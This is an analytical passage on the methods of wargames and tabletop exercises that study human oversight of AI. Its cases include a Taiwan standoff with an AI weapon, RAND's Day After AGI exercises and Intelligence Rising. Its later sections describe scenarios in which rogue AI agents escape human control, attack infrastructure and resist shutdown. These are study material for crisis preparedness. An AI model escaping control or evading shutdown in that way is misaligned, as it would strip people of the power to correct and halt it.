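Khan and Michael could score their judges because every question had a known answer. Whether a navy should let an AI system fire on approaching boats has no known answer, so researchers who put that question to national security experts can't score the experts' decisions. Instead, the researchers can give different teams different facts and compare what the teams decide. If teams give a weapon more freedom when they read that it is accurate, the researchers learn something about how people set limits on AI.

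### Turning a wargame into an experiment

Most wargames happen only once, according to *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) by Rubel, who led the wargaming department at the U.S. Naval War College. Suppose a team of officers plays through a crisis with an accurate AI weapon and lets it fire on its own. Researchers cannot tell from a single game whether the team did so because the weapon was accurate, because one player was forceful, or because an umpire had just sunk one of the team's ships.

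To separate the effect of a single fact from the influence of forceful players, researchers run the same scenario many times and randomly assign each team to one of several versions that differ only in that fact. Every team chooses from the same menu of actions, so researchers can record each action as 1 (chosen) or 0 (not chosen) and compare the versions. Forceful players are equally likely to land in any version, so with enough teams their influence averages out.

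Recruiting enough teams is difficult. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues favor experienced players because they resemble real decision-makers more closely than ordinary survey respondents do, but such people are scarce and busy. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) present the International Crisis Wargame, developed in 2018, as proof that the approach is workable. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), the same team used results from 580 players to study whether new technology makes nuclear war more likely. They found that uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to strike first.

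Researchers can also run more games by putting them online and letting non-experts play. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes SIGNAL, an online game in which three players run the fictional countries of Orange, Green and Purple for five rounds. In each round, players first place tokens on the map to show where they might act and lay face-down cards that reveal only the type of action. They then take turns carrying out actions or passing. Players score points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their home territory. In every game, two countries have ordinary nuclear weapons. In some games, they also have low-yield and electromagnetic ones, and the researchers study whether this makes players more willing to use a nuclear weapon.

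The first round of data collection for SIGNAL produced 447 usable online games and 32 board games. Fixed rules decide what happens, so no umpire can favor one side, and the online version automatically records every move and message. In early tests, even a superficial resemblance to a real country changed how people played, so Letchford and colleagues redrew the map and avoided having a red country. They acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the professional policymakers who often attend discussion-based games.

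### A standoff near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) applied the method to an AI weapon. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. The players took the roles of senior U.S. officials who advise the president, such as the deputy secretary of defense. For comparison, the researchers also had language models play the same game.

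The scenario is set in 2026. Small Chinese militia vessels are maneuvering dangerously close to a U.S. carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and one has fired on a helicopter without causing casualties. The group's commander asks permission to use a new AI defense system that links the ships' weapons, identifies friend and foe, and chooses targets. The system has passed its required tests but has never been used in a crisis. Players learn that letting it fire by itself would make it 25–30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid a wider crisis.

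Each team discusses the situation, describes the outcome it wants and selects any number of seven orders. Three cover who controls the weapon: the AI can choose targets and fire, the AI can choose targets while a human decides whether to fire, or humans can do both. The others range from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire whatever happens.

In the second move, the president has used the weapon, regardless of what each team advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the AI-enabled system opens fire on militia vessels and kills Chinese fishermen. The teams learn that the weapon did not perform as intended and how China has responded. They then choose from a second list of options, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and attack.

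| What Lamparth and colleagues varied | One version | Other version | Detectable effect on the teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weapon in assessing threats | 70–85% | 95–99% | No |
| Training of the crew | Basic, with hands-on practice for only part of the crew | Thorough | No |
| China's posture after the killings | Moves to control the seas and airspace around Taiwan | Protests, announces exercises and calls for calm | Yes |

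The two weapons differed greatly in accuracy, with the first misjudging as many as 30 threats in 100 and the second as few as one. The training comparison did not isolate training, because teams that read about a well-trained crew also read that the system had gone through tougher safety evaluation. If that version had made a difference, nobody could have said whether the crew or the testing was responsible.

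### How large an effect could 48 teams reveal?

Lamparth and colleagues summarize these results only as "Effect" or "No Effect". Whether "No Effect" is evidence that experts don't care how accurate an AI weapon is depends on how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

Suppose each version has n teams and about half of all teams choose a given action. The smallest difference between versions that the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

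(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much two groups typically differ by chance alone. A difference usually has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant. The extra 0.84 gives a real difference of this size an 80% chance of being statistically significant, known as 80% power.

If the 48 teams were split evenly, with 24 per version, the standard error is about 0.144. The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 40 percentage points, but would probably have missed anything much smaller. For example, 7 of the 24 teams with the inaccurate weapon might let the AI choose targets, compared with 17 of the 24 with the accurate one. A true difference of 20 points would matter a great deal to a navy, but this experiment would have failed to detect it about 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of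 detecting it, the researchers would have needed almost 100 teams per version, or nearly 900 experts in total.

Even a tie would be weak evidence that the two versions led to the same choices. If exactly half the teams in each version had let the AI choose targets, the same calculation would give a 95% interval for the true difference running from 28 percentage points in one direction to 28 in the other.

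Some of the most interesting questions are even harder to answer. For example, good training might matter mainly when the weapon is unreliable, because the crew then has more mistakes to catch. Researchers testing this would have to compare about 12 teams with 12 others, and could expect to detect only differences of about 57 points or more.

The sample size is 48 teams rather than 214 players, because each team hands in one set of orders and its members have heard the same arguments. Counting players would lower the detectable difference to about 19 points, but if a retired admiral persuaded four colleagues to keep a human in control of firing, it would treat one decision as five. Teams also seem to behave consistently between moves. Those that chose aggressive actions in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so again in the second, compared with 65% for those that had chosen de-escalatory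 ones. With so few teams, assigning several hawkish ones to the same version of the game by chance could hide an effect or create a false one.

Researchers could collect more data from the same people by having each player write down a private recommendation before the team discussion. That would give 214 separate answers, but they would show individual opinions rather than team decisions.

A smaller experiment shows how easily researchers can draw a broad claim from a null result. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games for *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, represented a fictional nuclear power facing a rival. Only one of the two groups had intelligence on the rival's AI capabilities. Players chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the groups'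 choices did not differ significantly. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities did not alter how players handled the crisis and that AI "does not pose risks on its own."

Even if all 29 choices were independent, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 52 points or more. The choices probably were not independent, because each group discussed the crisis in its own room with its own facilitator. The number of independent observations may be closer to the number of rooms than to 29. The games are weak evidence about how players react to a rival's AI, and even weaker evidence about whether AI makes crises more dangerous.

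### Other explanations for the missing effect

Accuracy may really have made little difference, because players may want a human to make the final decision however accurate the AI is. Keating (2026), a journalist at Vox, joined a session of the Taiwan game in fall 2025 and describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players, mostly congressional staffers and China specialists, played the Chinese side and were told that their AI system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required a human order before the system could fire, and none dropped this requirement as the crisis worsened. If most of Lamparth's teams also wanted a human to decide, a higher accuracy figure could have done little to change their orders.

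Some players may simply have overlooked the accuracy figure, which was one line in a long briefing full of ships, brigades and diplomatic incidents. They responded to China's posture, so they were paying some attention, but a percentage is easier to miss than news that China's leader has declared the time ripe to take Taiwan. Asking players at the end how accurate the weapon was would have shown who had noticed.

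The coding of the actions can also hide differences that matter for oversight. Lamparth and colleagues summarize a team's aggressiveness by counting its aggressive actions, subtracting its de-escalatory ones and adjusting for the total. Letting the AI fire by itself and having humans choose the targets and fire both count as aggressive, so a team that trusts the machine can get the same score as a team that refuses to use it. Holding fire until the president approves counts as de-escalatory, although it only refers the decision to the president, who might approve an attack. The classification, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective, is reasonable for comparing how warlike players are, but it does not measure trust in AI.

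### Setting limits from a conference room

The players in the Taiwan game act as overseers by deciding how much control humans will have over the weapon, but the crew would have to exercise that control. The players are more like Yan's participants who wrote permission rules in advance than like someone answering an approval prompt. The game does not test how the crew would perform, and even a strict rule can fail if the sailor who must approve each shot is exhausted or has two seconds to decide.

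The briefing describes sailors with too much to do, commanders struggling to interpret their orders, and human-operated defenses too slow for the number of threats. Keating's group read it in a comfortable conference room, over coffee and bagels. Three days of dangerous encounters pass between one slide and the next. Players may understand that the crew is tired, but they aren't tired themselves, and no superior will hold them responsible for the deaths. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke on this limit: "Nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under".

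The players' choices also don't change the outcome of the game. The president uses the weapon and it kills people, however carefully the team has restricted it. Keating's group had insisted on a human order before firing, but the system still opened fire and killed Americans. They could not learn whether human approval would have prevented the accident, because the script required it to happen.

Scripting the killings conflicts with Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' definition of a wargame, in which outcomes depend on what players do. One of them, Jacquelyn Schneider, also worked on the Taiwan game, so the departure was presumably deliberate. If cautious teams could avoid the killings, only reckless teams would have to respond to them, and any difference between China's two postures would be mixed up with differences between the teams. The script gives every team the same second problem, but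 it makes the first decision inconsequential.

### Games and experiments with AI advisers

In the Taiwan game, the AI is a weapon that players can restrict. Armed forces also use AI to recommend targets and plans, and in more recent research, participants work with such systems.

The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examined individual decisions in two experiments rather than a wargame. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, rather than the automation bias many people fear. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the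 aversion.

Holbrook's participants, by contrast, readily gave in to a robot, but they were often unsure of their own answers. Soldiers considering a strike that might kill many civilians have good reason to be cautious about any recommendation. Explanations that reduce this caution help only if they don't also lead soldiers to accept more bad advice.

Researchers studying individuals who decide separately, with 500 in each arm, could detect a difference of about 9 points, compared with 40 for the Taiwan teams. But they can't observe the arguments through which a team might correct or spread a member's error.

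The U.S. Air Force has run games in which staff officers use AI planning tools. Breaking Defense (2026) describes one in which six companies supplied the tools, and the human planners and the AI received the same briefing of about 20 pages. In an earlier game in Las Vegas, the Air Force reported that AI tools had made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense. The staff could have been faster because the AI did tedious work well or because they stopped checking it.

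Rubel's account of a large Naval War College game in 2000 should make readers wary of speed as a measure of success. Players had to act fast to avoid terrible losses. The directors pressed the small group playing the national leadership to decide quickly, which let the commanders below them strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official conclusion was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel argues that the game did not support that conclusion, because its national leadership had been so unrealistic.

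Other recent games use AI as a player instead of an adviser. For the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defense attachés spent five turns responding to an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis. The attachés and outside specialists then judged whether the AI had behaved like Russia. The game tested the opponent's realism, so it provides little evidence about how people supervise an AI on their own side.

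### Are wargames evidence?

Rubel cautiously answers yes. He calls the knowledge from wargames "indicative", meaning that a game can suggest possibilities and likely causes and effects but can't prove that events would unfold that way. He suggests that analysts treat a game as artificial military history and trace what happened back to the decisions and rulings that produced it, much as a historian would with a real battle. He gives less weight to outcomes when umpires steer events toward what the sponsor needs.

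He also warns that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality. No lives are at stake, no subordinates protest when a player puts them in danger, and players don't have to worry about what happens after the last move. In Cold War games, the American side often lost its amphibious ships because players had carelessly left them exposed.

Supporters of experiments can argue that such a bias does less harm when researchers compare versions of a game, but this holds only if the bias affects each version equally. If the artificial setting makes every team 20 points more willing to fire, the difference between teams with an accurate weapon and teams with an inaccurate one stays the same. With AI weapons, the bias may be unequal. A real official might reject an inaccurate weapon for fear of killing fishermen, while players who don't feel that fear might treat the two weapons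 alike. The experiment would then miss the effect the researchers were looking for, even if they ran more teams.

Some historical evidence suggests that simplifying a game can change how people play. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares two kinds of Cold War game played at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In the mathematicians' version, players were quick to launch nuclear weapons. In the social scientists' version, which was far more realistic and engaged players' emotions, they showed restraint. Emery attributes the difference mainly to realism. That is plausible, but the two groups also differed in training and outlook, and nobody randomly assigned them to their games.

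A deeper objection is that a controlled experiment requires researchers to know in advance what matters. Rubel, following the wargaming scholar John Hanley, argues that games suit problems so poorly understood that people can't say which factors are important. To write a menu of seven orders, researchers must first decide which orders are worth considering. A team that would have moved the carrier group out of range, or demanded a week of further tests, can't select that option. It can describe the plan in its own words, but the statistical comparison includes only choices from the menu.

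In CSIS's games, the two groups' menu choices were statistically indistinguishable, but their conversations reportedly differed. Players who did not know how much AI their rival used worried about it, wanted both sides to understand each other's systems and pushed for more diplomatic contact. With so few groups, this difference may have been due to chance or one talkative player, but a researcher who looked only at the menu choices would not have thought to test for it.

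Advocates of experimental control see open-ended games as the bigger risk. Schechter and colleagues complain that "guild-like communities" of wargamers have often resisted advances in social science. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) recommends simplifying games about AI and nuclear weapons so that researchers can vary one thing, such as whether players have an AI adviser, over dozens or even hundreds of runs. He compares such a game to chess, whose strict rules leave plenty of room for creativity. The comparison is fair up to a point, but governments in a crisis sometimes invent new kinds of moves, which chess players can't do.

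Practitioners also offer one of the best arguments for repeating games. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) report on a working group of experienced wargamers that examined how games mislead the officials who pay for them. They borrow a list of conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their results exactly. They write that all three are clearly present in wargaming. Their recommendations include using independent reviewers and making sure the sponsor's side can lose. A game that other people can rerun under written rules would remove the third condition.

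A single rich game can still be valuable. Schneider has described the Sigma games of the 1960s, in which influential U.S. officials took part, as prescient about the Vietnam War, according to an interview published by the Hoover Institution. But people tend to remember the games that predicted events correctly, and they would also need to count those that predicted wrongly to know how much to trust the next one.

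Tecott thinks supporters of experimental wargames are sometimes too modest. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to use games to explain events rather than predict them, but she points out that anyone who understands what causes a behavior should be better able to predict it. A well-designed game, repeated often enough, could at least change how likely people think an effect is. The Taiwan game can do this to a limited extent. It provides some evidence against an enormous effect of accuracy on experts' recommendations, but almost none about effects of 10 or 20 points.

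Although the conflict in a wargame is simulated, Rubel observes that players who have to run a command really do pass information, give orders and coordinate with one another, and he is willing to treat records of this as experimental data. The same is true of a team deciding how far to trust an AI weapon. The players really do read or skip the accuracy figure, defer to the admiral or challenge him, and ask for more evidence or settle for what they have. With recordings of all 48 discussions, researchers could count how many teams mentioned the weapon's error rate before choosing their orders.

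## Tabletop exercises on AI crises

The teams in the Taiwan game had to hand in orders, which the researchers could count. Participants in a tabletop exercise mostly talk, so the results depend on what they say and what somebody writes down. Their roles also tend to involve less direct oversight of AI. Many play ministers or presidential advisers who would have to step in if a developer or an agency could not contain a problem alone.

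### How a Day After exercise works

RAND, an American research organization, runs such exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. By October 2025, its researchers had run nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, a member of the team. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The format is based on RAND's older Day After method, which Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, applied to nuclear proliferation after the Cold War.

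*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 people, who don't prepare beforehand. In the version reported, participants play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the U.S. president on national security, and the facilitator plays the national security advisor. The role-play is light. For example, someone playing the treasury secretary should represent the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary.

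An expert briefs the group on a crisis set in the near future and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow. In the second turn, the expert explains how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the group discusses it again. The designers wrote this development in advance, so the group cannot prevent it. At the end, the facilitator asks participants to reconsider their first response, and some groups also discuss what could have been done before the crisis.

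Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts who watched it then search the notes for the questions that participants' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or response plans, they thought it needed. The notes cover needs that participants only implied as well as those they stated, so the analysts have to use considerable judgment. Smith and colleagues do not report checking whether two analysts working separately would have drawn the same list from the same notes.

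The short format lets RAND repeat an exercise with many groups, but it limits how deeply participants can think. Two hours split among 14 participants gives each less than nine minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for briefings.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are happening around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

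Participants' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, requiring a forceful response to keep China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants might want China to join an international coalition. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

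Participants predictably wanted to know who was behind the attack, since the designers had withheld that information and asked them how to respond without it. The more informative finding is that the responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could make it an enemy when the United States needed its help in the second.

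A developer who is unsure about an approval prompt can usually refuse it without doing much harm. Participants looked for similarly safe choices and found a few measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But they also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses.

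All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it. Participants did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how to coordinate with the companies that made and operated them, some of which might be abroad. This suggests that officials may have the authority to order a shutdown but no practical way to carry it out.

In the second turn, every group also wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

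The four groups had very different members:

| Participants in Robot Insurgency | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. A point that came up in all four runs, such as the doubts about a shutdown, therefore came up among officials too. When Smith and colleagues attribute a point to "one exercise", readers cannot tell whether it came from experienced officials or from a group of mostly junior analysts.

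Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control" because its effects could be so large. That is a reasonable way to choose a scenario, but it limits what the exercise can show about oversight. Participants never had to recognize that AI agents had escaped human control, because the expert told them so at the start of the second turn.

A single scenario also covers only a small part of what could go wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) varies loss-of-control scenarios by whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself, which gives eight kinds of crisis. In Robot Insurgency, the harm is very tangible, and 26 deaths leave little doubt that there is an emergency. If the agents had been quietly altering bank records, participants might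 have spent the whole first turn deciding whether anything serious was happening.

### Deciding whether it is a crisis

Senior officials in Europe had more trouble with that question. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes Day After exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

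In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor offers an equally capable model with few safeguards. The new model is open-weight, so people can download and run it themselves.

Participants debated when the pace and scale of the attacks would amount to a national crisis rather than a routine problem for cybersecurity agencies. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear triggers, participants spent time on this question instead of responding to the attacks. One of the priorities to emerge was a set of "escalation thresholds", agreed in advance, for when a problem should move from an agency to the national leadership. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants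 in a series of ten exercises about an AI-designed virus also discussed escalation thresholds. But its summary pairs them with deterrence, so they probably concern the escalation of conflict, and the two results should not be treated as the same finding.

A referral threshold might, for instance, require the cybersecurity agency to notify the cabinet within an hour if AI-assisted attacks disable three hospitals in one day. The official on duty would then only have to check whether the threshold had been met, and nobody could accuse them of overreacting. An agreed rule could be especially useful when the government has a stake in how the attacks are classified. In the FlowGPT scenario, acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted, which gave it a strong incentive to call the attacks routine.

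But the exercises do not show where to set the threshold. Setting it means trading misses against false alarms, as with the response criterion for approval prompts. Every session was about a crisis that got worse, so participants had no chance to raise a false alarm. Organizers could learn more by including sessions in which the attacks turn out to be routine.

The exercises also do not show that thresholds would improve the response. Debating whether there is a crisis can be useful, because an unnecessary emergency can do harm too. The participants' request is good evidence that they felt the lack of a rule, but testing whether a rule helps would require comparing groups with and without one. A threshold that only requires an agency to notify the cabinet has the same weakness as the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment, because the cabinet still has to decide what to do.

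The officials also had too little information to decide well. They could not independently assess FlowGPT's risks and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. The open-weight model in the second turn made their position worse by removing the leverage they had over the first developer. Even a prompt referral may be of little use to a cabinet in this position.

### Intelligence Rising and its facilitators

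Participants in RAND's exercise could not affect what happened in the second turn, whereas players' decisions change the course of events in Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls the game a tabletop exercise, although it also fits Lin-Greenberg's definition of a wargame.

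Two of the four teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, every team devises up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies. It can keep either choice secret. The teams commit at the same time, and the facilitator then decides what happens.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. In these games, companies emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Government policy was slow and usually reacted to events. Even when teams agreed to slow down, trust was hard to establish and deception was common.

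These findings come from three facilitators' recollections. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill out a form describing the main events, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. A fourth co-author, who had not facilitated the games, used the forms to prepare notes to refresh the facilitators' memories. Each facilitator then listed insights separately, and the fourth co-author led a discussion in which the three grouped them.

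Memory can distort such findings because people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Suppose a treaty collapsed in 10 of the 43 games, and facilitators filled out forms for eight of those 10 because they found them more interesting. The forms would show a collapse in 8 of the 17 games with forms, or 47%, when the true figure was 23%. The facilitators might honestly report that treaties "often" collapsed, and the forms would seem to confirm it.

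A game's design can also produce a finding. Governments may have seemed slow partly because the rules allowed them only two policy actions per turn. The designers set this limit to make attention scarce, which is realistic enough, but it makes the game weak evidence that real governments will be slow.

The facilitators' opinions matter even more, because they had to decide such things as how safe an advanced AI was. A facilitator who expects a race to end badly might rule that an AI built in a hurry is unsafe, see a disaster follow, and come away more worried about races. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running the games greatly increased their concern about an AI race. This may reflect something they learned from the players or something they put into the game themselves. The three facilitators also helped design the game, wrote the paper together and regularly compared experiences,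 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. RAND relies less on memory because its notetakers write during the discussion, but its analysts also interpret exercises that their own team designed. In *Intelligence Rising*, CSER, the Cambridge research center that helped develop the game of the same name, describes surveying players before and after play and observing them during it. Surveys can show whether players changed their minds about AI, but not whether they were right to do so.

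### Finding problems and predicting behavior

Smith and colleagues justify their exercises partly by citing Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy. In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), Parson argues that exercises suit poorly understood problems, as Rubel argues of wargames. They can produce ideas and reveal overlooked connections, but he warns against using them to make predictions or test hypotheses.

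One of his examples comes from a crisis game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. A military planner realized that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as people had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, which aircraft could burn. Anyone could check the fuel supply afterward, so the finding didn't depend on whether the planner was typical or the game was realistic. In a 1990 simulation of a reform of Britain's health service, the people buying care came under budget pressure and pushed hospitals to lower quality. That result is harder to check, but the organizers learned from it that they should negotiate measures of quality before the reform began.

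Some simple arithmetic shows why exercises are better at finding problems than at measuring how common a response is. If a share p of all groups would notice a particular problem, the chance that at least one of n independent groups notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30% of groups would notice a problem, four runs of an exercise give a 76% chance of finding it, and ten runs give a 97% chance. In Robot Insurgency, only one group pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate their response. One group's observation is enough for engineers to investigate whether the government has a secure alternative.

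Four runs are far less informative about what officials would do. If all four groups had recommended the same shutdown, and RAND had drawn them at random from real governments, a 95% confidence interval for the share of governments that would do the same would still run from about 40% to 100%. RAND instead invited people it considered suitable, most of whom were not officials. They also discussed a shutdown without having to order one and face the consequences.

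Participants' prior beliefs also affected what they recommended. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion program to achieve AGI and an American company then claims to have achieved it. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. RAND could have obtained quite different recommendations by inviting different people.

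Girven says the series aims for "not prediction but preparedness", which is the right aim for this method. But he also calls the runs a growing "empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. Running many exercises is not enough for that if each group contains whoever was available and the designers keep adjusting the scenario, as they did between runs of Robot Insurgency.

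When participants in an exercise say that no plan exists, they may simply not know of one. In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the institute's report, quotes one attendee as saying afterward that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The attendee knew of no plan, but a government office might still have one, which a researcher could check by asking the agencies. Still, a plan that the relevant people have never heard of would be of little use in the first hours of a crisis.

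RAND's analysts also look for capabilities and plans that participants want, so every exercise is likely to produce a list of them. The length of that list doesn't measure how unprepared the government is. Participants can also be wrong about what would help. For example, they might want a faster way to identify an attacker, but officials might not trust its answer enough to act on it.

Parson warns that the vividness of an exercise makes people too confident in its lessons. In one case he cites, the director of a U.S. Air Force game concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons against selected Soviet military targets without starting a general nuclear war. Parson's main remedy is a long, critical debriefing in which participants question the scenario as well as their own decisions. RAND's facilitators ask participants to look back on the exercise, but a two-hour session leaves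 little time to debate thoroughly whether the scenario made sense.

Parson was also skeptical about using games to teach officials, which is close to the main purpose of Intelligence Rising. According to a 2007 blog summary of his chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, he objected that such teaching assumes the designers have understood something true and important that the officials have not. This objection is strong for AI, where the designers are often guessing too.

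### Different games for different questions

Organizers can learn more if they decide beforehand what kind of answer they need. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarize a classification by Bartels, a specialist in policy games. The table applies it to AI.

| Bartels's type of policy game | Purpose | Example for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Learn how experts think a problem works | Robot Insurgency |
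| Alternative conditions | See how different conditions affect decisions | The Taiwan game, with a more or less accurate weapon |
| Innovation | Find options that depart from current practice | A hypothetical session to invent ways of disabling infected robots |
| Evaluation | Judge participants' actions against a standard | A hypothetical drill to see whether staff notify the right person in time |

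War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, written for officials who commission games, explains that broad questions tend to yield topics for later analysis, while focused ones tend to yield more specific hypotheses. Organizers go wrong when they treat the result of an exploratory game as if they had tested it.

RAND plans to make Robot Insurgency more focused. In future runs, some participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly, and others may receive written playbooks to criticize. If RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without the ability to identify the attacker quickly, as in the wargame experiments, it could begin to learn whether that ability changes their decisions. The exercise would still not show whether anyone can build such a capability. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks recommends combining games with modeling and other exercises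 because a game cannot credibly predict how well a new weapon will perform.

Evaluation games are difficult for now because they require a standard to judge decisions against. Nobody could have judged whether the European officials referred the FlowGPT attacks to the cabinet too late, because there was no rule for when to refer them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system escapes human control. He distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The first kind needs a response plan, which people can practice. For the second, practice is of little use, and governments have to invest in prevention and resilience beforehand.

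AI developers could help make tabletop exercises more realistic. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes that developers analyze how failures of control could lead to serious losses and share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in these exercises. The scenarios could include a developer's actual arrangements, such as which team can halt a model and whom that team must inform. RAND's fictional crises omit these details, but a referral could easily fail because of them.

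Such an exercise would need participants from the developer as well as the government. The UK AI Security Institute helped develop the FlowGPT exercises, but those sessions tested officials who played members of a cabinet. In the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, participants played the roles of agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, even though the crisis began in an AI laboratory. The laboratory's staff would probably see the first warning signs. A drill with those staff, even if announced in advance, could measure how long a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to halt the system.

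## How results depend on who plays

Laboratory staff in such a drill would be playing themselves, but much of the research described so far relied on substitutes. Holbrook had students decide whether to fire missiles, Parrish had online workers judge stories, and RAND had junior analysts sit in for cabinet members. Professional overseers are busy and expensive, so researchers will go on using other people. How much harm this does depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

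### Average behavior and response to a change

A researcher may want to know how often overseers approve dangerous commands, or whether a new prompt makes them approve fewer. Students might approve 60% of dangerous commands with the old prompt and 45% with the new one, while professional developers approve 40% and 25%. The students' results would then overstate the professionals' error rate by 20 percentage points, but would correctly estimate the prompt's effect, a drop of 15 points. If the new prompt only told the professionals what they already knew, however, they might approve 40% with either prompt, and the students' results would be misleading about its effect too.

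A gap in average behavior therefore doesn't prove that one group is a poor substitute for another, and the lack of a gap doesn't prove that it is a good one. Researchers have to run the same comparison in both groups and check whether the effects differ, which takes a lot of people. If 100 students and 100 developers saw each prompt, 400 people in all, the smallest difference between the two effects that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

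(1.96 + 0.84) × √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.28

This is the formula from the Taiwan game with four groups instead of two. A prompt that cut students' mistakes by 15 points but had no effect on developers' mistakes would probably go unnoticed.

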